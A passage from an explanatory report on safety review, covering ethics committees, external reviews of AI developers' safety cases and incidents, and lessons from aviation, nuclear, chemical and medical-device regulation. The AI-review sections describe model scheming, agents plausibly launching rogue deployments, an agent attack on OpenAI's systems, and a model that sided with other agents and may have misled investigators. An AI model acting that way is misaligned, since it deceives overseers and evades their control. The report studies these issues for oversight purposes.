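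The trial would compare two common practices, continuing or withholding milk feeds while premature babies receive a blood transfusion. Doctors would tell parents about the trial and enrol each baby unless the parents opted out. Nine committees approved the plan, and three rejected it because they considered this form of consent invalid. Two committees picked at random from the 12 would disagree 41% of the time.

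The committees agreed on much else. None of the 12 objected to the use of electronic patient records, and ten questioned a sentence suggesting that babies might benefit from taking part. Nine raised concerns about the opt-out consent, but six of them accepted it after hearing from the researchers. Only 27 of the 88 committees that the health authorities approached had agreed to take part in such an exercise, so these 12 may not be typical.

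Other studies found disagreement. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* cites several, and *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes a sepsis genetics project that went to committees across Europe. In three countries, the decisions differed between hospitals, and one country did not let any of its citizens take part.

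The British committees had the same facts but disagreed about whether a parent's silence counts as consent, which more evidence wouldn't settle, so their disagreement doesn't prove that some were careless. But it means an approval depends partly on who gave it, and a company free to choose its reviewers could look for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for auditors to prevent this. Gale and colleagues ask for guidance on opt-out consent, so that committees no longer have to settle the question case by case. Similarly, the shop's owner could decide once whether software may refuse a customer, and write the answer into the criteria for the gate.

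### Boards that companies appointed

A company's ethics board usually has less power than a research ethics committee, because the company can reject its advice or dissolve it. On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met or reviewed anything. The dispute was about who should sit on the council, although the case is often cited as an example of failed ethics review.

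Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, is a better test because its board did give an answer. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. The board had not reviewed that use. It objected publicly, and within days Axon paused the project and nine board members resigned.

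The vote did not prevent the announcement. The public objections may have had more effect, although many other people also criticised the plan. The same board had been more successful in 2019, when it advised against face recognition on body cameras and Axon agreed not to sell it. Axon had no such product on the market at the time, so the advice was fairly easy to follow.

Internal reviewers can also stop a product. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had turned down a financial company that wanted AI to help decide whom to lend money to. An internal committee with the power to refuse the work had discussed the idea for weeks and feared that the system would repeat existing racial and gender biases. The public knows about the case because Google staff described it to a reporter, and outsiders cannot tell how many doubtful projects the committee approved.

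### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Some outsiders have reviewed an AI developer's reasoning with almost no help from the developer. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

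DeepMind's argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it.
2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

If both steps are correct, the model can't cause severe harm. If the first step is wrong, the test results don't rule out severe harm, because a model without those abilities might still be dangerous.

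The first step relies on a comparison with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage it. Barrett and colleagues found no case studies or formal threat modelling to support this, and offered two counterexamples.

In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In both cases, ordinary controls didn't catch a single bad change before it reached a powerful system, even though nobody had hidden it.

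The main claim in DeepMind's diagram covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, and such a model could submit a change just like CrowdStrike's. It would need little stealth, because people would probably take the change for a mistake. This would answer DeepMind if it replied that both events were accidents and so have little to do with scheming. The Knight Capital example is weaker. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so Barrett and colleagues set their own threshold for financial losses at $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that.

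The reviewers also found that the safety case did not describe the system. It did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and safeguards, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. DeepMind had described three threats (sabotage of code, research and decisions) but published no structured hazard analysis with causes, consequences and severity. Without a system description and a hazard analysis, a reviewer can't judge how much harm the model could do or how strong the evidence needs to be.

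On the second step, Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

The paper's main text includes no reply from DeepMind to these criticisms. The paper praises the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and attributes the gaps to the state of the whole field. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

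The review came too late to affect the release. DeepMind published the safety case in May 2025 and expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but the review did not appear until the following April. The review took four person-months of work, which would be hard to fit between a model's final tests and its launch. A shorter review might have found much of the same, since many of the concerns occurred to the reviewers on first reading, especially to those with experience in AI and safety engineering. Barrett and colleagues add that, with closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information instead of spending time trying to reconstruct it.

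### What developers let outsiders see

Other reviewers have worked inside the companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. Nobody could have reached that conclusion by testing public products. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary that presents the exercise as a model for Congress, stresses that the companies had no right to approve the final report.

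The terms were stricter when investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's July incident. They were stricter still in one respect when METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

| Review | What the reviewers could use | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case | The published case and a clarification of its main claim | No access to internal evidence |
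| Frontier Risk Report | Internal models at four companies and private information about their use | The companies could not veto the report |
| OpenAI's July incident | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, talks with nine researchers | OpenAI chose the dates in scope, agreed to seven questions and could redact non-public information |
| Research speed at Anthropic | Eleven weeks on site, internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information and dropped one planned check |

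At OpenAI, the seven questions covered what the agents did and why. They did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, or whether its investigation and repairs were adequate. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, but the answer was likely to shift some attention from the company to the benchmark.

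Wijk and colleagues nonetheless thanked OpenAI's staff for their openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They also described its limits at length. They could not query the research model behind most of the attack. Because they had so much material and so little time, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and siding too readily with the other agents, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

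METR had more time at Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, but could publish less of what it found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other work, before METR had reached a conclusion.

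Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that the public received the verdict without the evidence. METR also accepts that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends showing some safety information to trusted evaluators but not to everyone, because it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. That is a good argument for some secrecy, but a weaker one for letting the company alone decide what to remove, since the company could also use that right to hide an embarrassing finding.

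As a safeguard, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest another safeguard, publishing a redacted report but giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The directors could then see whether a redaction protected confidential information or the company's reputation.

Factors other than money can also threaten reviewers' independence. METR takes no payment from the companies for its assessments, but it depends on them for access and free use of their models. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. One member of the team at Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work.

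METR has still disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

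### Access, publication and veto

Insiders know where to look. For example, an employee could have told DeepMind's reviewers within minutes which teams used the model. But insiders can also stop noticing an assumption they are used to. People who had never worked on DeepMind's safety case soon doubted the assumption that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Since insiders and outsiders make different mistakes, it is useful to ask which powers each should have as reviewers.

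The strongest evidence that reviewers can change a decision concerns their access. OpenAI first planned to have its investigators on site for two days, and gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board. These transcripts covered well over 95% of the board's activity. The investigators report that each return visit substantially deepened their understanding. With only the first two days, they would have published a much weaker account.

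The right to publish makes access useful to people outside the company. Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below a doubling and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR had read both versions and could point out the difference. But publication mostly works by embarrassing the company, often after the decision has been made. It can also lead to repairs. Bot Mutiny notes that, in a separate three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its live systems, though METR has not verified this.

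None of these outside reviewers could veto anything, so the case for a veto rests on indirect evidence. Researchers made commitments while Stanford held their funding, and Google's cloud committee turned a customer away. Axon went ahead despite its board's vote, and many ICLR authors dropped their concessions once reviewers no longer had power over them. All four cases favour a veto, but the reviews differed in many other ways, and nobody has tested the same review with and without one. The record of the British ethics committees suggests that any veto should come with written criteria and a right of appeal, so that decisions depend less on who holds it.

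The veto can belong to an insider, who can act within an hour when an agent is already attacking another company. An outside team may need weeks to understand the system. The insider needs protection from the people whose launch she delays, and outsiders with access and a right to publish can reveal whether she ever uses her veto.

The shop's owner could give the veto over the refund agent to a manager outside customer service, whose budget doesn't gain from refusals. Twice a year, an adviser from a consumer group could read 50 refusals and publish how many she thinks were wrong. She should draw the sample from the log herself, because a department that picks its own cases may leave out the ones that matter.

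## How aviation, nuclear power, process plants and medical devices compare

The shop's owner can give someone a veto over the refund agent and later take it away. An aircraft manufacturer can't take away its regulator's veto, because the law gives the regulator the final decision on whether a new airliner can fly. Nuclear reactors, chemical plants and medical devices have their own reviews, some as strict as aviation's and some much looser. Safety engineers often suggest that agent developers copy these fields. How much they could copy depends on what happens to a design during each review.

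### A flight-control function

Suppose a manufacturer wants software that moves an airliner's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to stop the nose from rising too far. Under ARP4754B, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, engineers start from what the function does and work down to its parts. A companion document, ARP4761A, describes how to analyse safety during this process. The engineers list the ways the function could fail, such as pushing the nose down at the wrong moment, and rate the worst credible effect of each. The rating determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously the software must be developed.

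The ratings and frequencies in this table come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The last column gives the matching levels in DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software.

| Rating | Typical effect | Permitted frequency per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | D |
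| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | A |

In aviation, a failure that could crash the aircraft, such as wrongly pushing the nose down, is catastrophic. No single fault may cause such a failure, however unlikely the fault is, so a function that can do this can't depend on one sensor. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software, compared with 26 for level D and none for level E. The developers must show, for instance, that all the code traces back to a requirement. The FAA then judges the evidence, although it delegates much of this work to the manufacturer's employees. After certification, any modification requires at least an assessment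 of how it affects the original safety analysis. The result may be a statement that the analysis still holds, or a new plan for showing that the aircraft is safe.

The target of one in a billion, or 10^-9, began as a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took severe accidents to happen about once in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Checking that all the possible causes together stayed below that level was impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

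10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9

The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It warns that meeting the figure isn't enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that engineers have applied such failure-rate targets only to hardware. For software, they rely on a rigorous process to find and correct mistakes, and the standards deliberately avoid assigning it a failure probability. Nobody has measured the failure rate of flight-control software at one in a billion hours, and no feasible test could do so.

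### A reactor, a chemical plant and a medical device

Reactor designers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged. They list events that could start an accident, such as a loss of grid power, and trace which safety systems would have to fail before the fuel overheated. They multiply the frequency of the starting event by the chance of each later failure to get the frequency of one sequence, then add up the frequencies of all the sequences.

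Suppose a nuclear plant loses grid power once in 20 years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 100. If the generators fail independently, the plant loses all power about once in 200,000 years. But if one generator failure in 20 has a cause that disables both, such as a flood, the plant loses all power about once in 34,000 years. In 2011 a tsunami disabled almost all the backup generators at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

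The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, alongside fixed engineering requirements. An operator can make some changes without the commission's approval if a written evaluation shows, among other things, that they would raise the chance of an accident by no more than a minimal amount. Otherwise the commission must amend the licence first.

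American chemical plants face looser regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards, which they often do using HAZOP, and to revisit the analysis at least every five years. But it doesn't license the process, so the company decides when the plant is ready to start.

The company must follow a procedure called management of change. Before altering a chemical, a piece of equipment or an operating procedure, it has to record the technical reason, the effect on safety, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. It must also train the affected workers before they restart the process. Only replacements that meet the original specification are exempt. The Flixborough explosion of 1974 followed the kind of change these rules are meant to control. The plant's operator had removed a cracked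 reactor and connected the reactors on either side with a temporary pipe, without properly calculating the forces on it. The pipe failed about two months later.

Under the international standard ISO 14971, the maker of a medical device starts from its intended use and foreseeable misuse. The maker of software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs, for example, would treat a missed case as a hazardous situation, then estimate how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. To reduce the risk, the maker should try a safer design first, then protective measures such as rejecting blurred photographs, and then warnings. The maker also weighs the remaining risk against the benefit to patients, and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale.

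The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most software of this kind before sale, and a significant change normally needs another review. That would make frequent retraining impractical, so since December 2022 US law has let the FDA approve a change plan in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the likely effects on safety. The maker could then retrain its software for a new camera without applying again if the new version passed the agreed tests. Changing the software to look for a different disease would probably fall outside the plan.

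### Agent development beside the older regimes

The table describes American practice. Its last column describes an ordinary business agent, with the rules for the largest AI developers where they differ.

| | Aircraft function | Reactor | Chemical plant | Medical device | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's employees | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The company | The FDA, for most devices of moderate or high risk | The owner; for the model, its developer |
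| What the designers specify | Each function and how it may fail | The design and its operating limits | The process and its safe limits | Intended use, users and performance | Purpose, tools and permissions, but little of the behaviour |
| What they quantify | Hardware failures | Core damage and large releases | Usually rough ratings of likelihood and severity | Severity and, where possible, probability of harm | Scores on chosen tests |
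| What a change triggers | A fresh look at the safety assessment | A written evaluation, sometimes a licence amendment | A review before the change | A new application, unless an approved plan covers it | Whatever the team has decided |
| Incident reports | Manufacturers must report listed failures; crews can report in confidence | Within hours for serious events | Serious releases within eight hours | Deaths and serious injuries, usually within 30 days | Mostly voluntary; a legal duty for the largest developers in some states |
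| A skipped step | No certificate, a fine or a grounded fleet | A fine or an order to shut down | A fine | No permission to sell, or a recall | Often nothing; fines for the largest developers |

Of the four industries, chemical plants are the most similar to AI agents, because in both cases the owner decides whether to make a change. But a plant's owner must record why a change is safe before making it, and an inspector can ask to see the record.

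### What does not carry over

An aircraft engineer can check software against a full list of requirements, but nobody can write such a list for an agent that reads whatever customers send. A model's developer can't solve this by certifying the model once for all its buyers, either. McDermid and colleagues describe a similar attempt in the car industry, where a standard allows engineers to assess a part without knowing its final use. When one of them advised on an electric motor, the analysis had to cover vehicles with one, two or three motors in different places. This was more complex than analysing one actual vehicle, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

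Reactor analysts know roughly how often a valve sticks because thousands of similar valves have been in service. A model has no comparable failure rate because its results depend so heavily on the wording of its input. Analysts also can't safely multiply the failure rates they measure on test emails, because the failures may not be independent. If a shop used a second copy of the model to check each refund, for example, the same false story might get past both copies. McDermid and colleagues raise this objection to safety arguments that rely on one AI system to check another, and suggest that the checker would need to be a different model trained on different data.

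The pace of change is another obstacle. Aircraft rules are written for designs that stay much the same for decades, which leaves time for years of analysis. The refund agent's model may have a successor within three months. McDermid and colleagues note that engineers do most traditional safety work by hand, and that this work has focused more on the decision to deploy than on updates.

Failure rates also mean little when failures come from someone looking for weaknesses rather than from a process like metal fatigue. Suppose that one email in a million contains wording that makes the refund agent pay a false claim. The shop would receive such an email by chance about once in five and a half years, but an attacker who discovers the wording can use it every day.

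### What does carry over

Management of change needs no failure rates, so the shop could adopt it at once. The exemption for like-for-like replacements would hardly ever apply, though. A new pump can match the old one's specification, but a reworded instruction or a new model version, even one the developer calls a minor update, may change decisions on claims. The shop should therefore treat both as changes.

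An advance plan, like the ones the FDA approves for medical software, would keep this manageable. For a new version of the same model, the plan could be to run the comparison on past emails and temporarily return to a $20 refund limit. A manager outside customer service would approve the plan once. Switching to another developer's model, or giving the agent a voucher tool, would fall outside the plan and need a full review.

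Matching the rigour of analysis to the severity of a failure also suits AI agents, and it would save work. An error in the agent's greeting needs little analysis, while the payment limit and the alert about dangerous products need a great deal. However, aviation's scale would miss small harms that an agent repeats, like Microsoft's triggers for ethical review, because it rates one failure at a time.

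The FAA has a rule for faults that nobody notices, such as a failed warning light. For serious cases, an acceptable approach is to check often enough that the fault's average rate multiplied by the time between checks is no more than 1 in 1,000. If the shop's danger alert silently breaks about once in 1,000 days, staff would need to test it every day, which they could do by sending the agent an invented complaint about a smoking kettle.

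Shared incident reporting is harder for one business to copy. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, and other crews learn from the reports. The FAA will usually waive the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A shop that discovers a new way that its agent can be deceived has no equivalent place to report it, although hundreds of businesses may use the same model. State laws on incident reports mainly cover the largest developers, who may never hear of the shop's loss.

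Of these industries' practices, requiring a regulator's permission is the hardest to apply to ordinary agents, because no regulator could examine every one. Requiring permission is more practical for very capable models, or for agents in fields that already have a regulator. McDermid and colleagues suggest that a maritime authority, for example, should judge an AI system that plans ships' routes, while a national AI regulator supplies knowledge about the underlying models. The maritime authority has neither the powers nor the staff to assess risks outside shipping.

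### The Boeing 737 MAX

The older regimes can fail even when everyone appears to follow the procedure. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which moved the stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. In both accidents the sensor was wrong. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS acted again five seconds later.

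According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem, correct it immediately and follow a procedure they already knew. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on a single sensor.

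Boeing tested the assumption in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It didn't simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots didn't face the other effects of that fault. On the accident flights, the control column shook to warn of a stall while the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and heights. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes.

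Boeing also changed MCAS during development, revising it in March 2016 to work at low speeds. The NTSB records that pilots evaluated the revised function in a simulator and that its rating stayed the same. Boeing therefore reviewed the change but kept the mistaken assumption. AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports congressional findings that Boeing did not share critical changes to MCAS with the FAA and presented MCAS as a modification to an existing system.

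The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft. A third pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening, and the crew cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain reported several warnings afterwards but did not mention cutting the power, which had saved the flight, according to a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The next crew therefore did not know how the previous crew had solved the problem.

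Good Morning America reports that after the first crash, an FAA analysis projected more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years if MCAS stayed unchanged. The FAA had the power to ground the aircraft, but it let them keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix and used that power only after the second crash.

For agents, the equivalent of Boeing's assumption is that a person will step in. The refund agent's safety case relies on staff reading the refunds held for release. If the supervisor tests the staff with false claims, she should do it on a busy Monday, with angry emails arriving and other alerts sounding, because an attack might well produce those conditions. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers should similarly verify, with help from pilots and specialists in human behaviour, that crews will recognise each warning and have a reasonable chance of acting on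 it in time.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. In his official 2009 review of the accident, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the aircraft's safety case, which had been completed the year before the fire.

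Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise that confirmed what they already believed. BAE Systems, which wrote it, left about 40% of the hazards open and a further 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

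The danger had also built up through changes to the aircraft. The hot duct was part of the original design. Engineers later added a cooling system that kept the duct hot for longer in flight, and air-to-air refuelling created a new way for fuel to escape. A reviewer who looked at only one of these changes could easily miss how they combined.

A year without incidents is very little evidence of how safely an agent will handle a new tool or a rare event, but its developers will be tempted to conclude that it is safe, as those responsible for the Nimrod did about the aircraft. A reviewer should begin with the hazards still marked open and ask who has read the evidence behind the closed ones. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger. Agent developers could follow that advice, especially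 now that a language model can produce 200 pages of plausible argument in a few minutes.

### Attempts to certify machine learning

The aviation industry is slowly trying to adapt its methods to machine learning. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, began work in 2019. The committee expected to publish its standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many agents, is due in mid-2027.

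Pai uses a system that warns pilots of No Entry signs during taxiing to show what a numerical target might mean for a trained model. The warning only backs up the pilots' own eyes, so losing it is classed as a minor failure. From the frequency permitted for such failures, he derives a limit of one missed sign warning in 5,000 flights for the part that contains the model. The software examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if it detects one in enough of them.

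Suppose that six detections are enough and the model misses a sign in one image out of ten. If the misses were independent, the software would fail to confirm about one sign in 20,000, well within the limit. But the 12 images show the same sign in the same light. If dirt makes the model miss it in one image, the model may well miss it in all 12, and at worst the software would overlook one sign in ten. A system can therefore appear to meet its overall target when it doesn't, if the calculation treats repeated attempts as independent. The same problem arises when an agent checks its own work.

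A stricter approach is to check every case, as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) do in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for systems that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The correct advice exists in a table, but the table is too large for current aircraft computers. The researchers train a small neural network to reproduce the table, check its output against every entry, and store the correct advice for the entries it gets wrong. The aircraft looks up these stored corrections before using the network. In the best designs, the network reproduces at least 97% of the data, and the combined system always gives the correct advice at the points in the table.

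The guarantee covers only those points, and the researchers used simplified versions of the real systems. The guarantee also depends on knowing the right answers in advance, which nobody does for a customer's emails. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have shown conventional methods to be compatible with machine learning for selected uses, up to the level for "major" failures. Beyond that level, they write, the usual checking methods are insufficient.

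Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose bringing numerical limits into AI law more directly. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. A statistical tool would then test many small variations of those inputs and estimate an upper bound on the failure rate, without access to the model's internals. This would make the regulator state how much risk it accepts, which current AI laws leave vague. But the tool assumes a particular distribution of the model's confidence scores, which doesn't always hold. It also deliberately leaves out attackers, which is a serious omission for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

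### Whether the comparison flatters the older fields

Levy and Perl present aviation as proof that complex systems can meet measurable safety limits, and add that no recorded airliner crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. The 737 MAX crashes do not necessarily contradict this, because MCAS did what its designers had specified. The standard ensures that software meets its requirements, but here the requirements themselves were dangerous. Leaving such cases out of the record makes the certification process look better than it is.

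The comparison also makes aviation look more rigorous than it is in other ways. The one-in-a-billion target excludes software, and the FAA considers it unfeasible to quantify crew errors. CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* reports from the congressional investigation that the MAX met existing standards yet was unsafe. An AI developer could fairly object to a demand for a failure rate that aviation has never demonstrated for its own software.

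The argument for the older fields' methods is their results. Flying on a large airline is extremely safe, and the FAA has kept the Concorde figures on the grounds that the whole approach, including the rule against relying on any single part, has worked in service. Nobody can say how much certification contributed to this safety, because pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control improved over the same decades. But the aviation industry has had far more time to find its mistakes than agent developers have.

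A comparison can also be useful where two fields differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the analogy object that AI has many more uses than nuclear technology, is harder to detect and involves more private companies. Hatz answers that it is still useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Similarly, agent developers can't use the 10^-9 target, but working out why shows them which evidence they lack.

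A stronger argument for the older fields is that they can stop a product and learn from its failure. After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months while Boeing changed the software and regulators revised pilot training. Investigators in several countries published what had gone wrong, including the FAA's own mistakes. When an AI agent causes harm, the company that built it usually decides how much to disclose.
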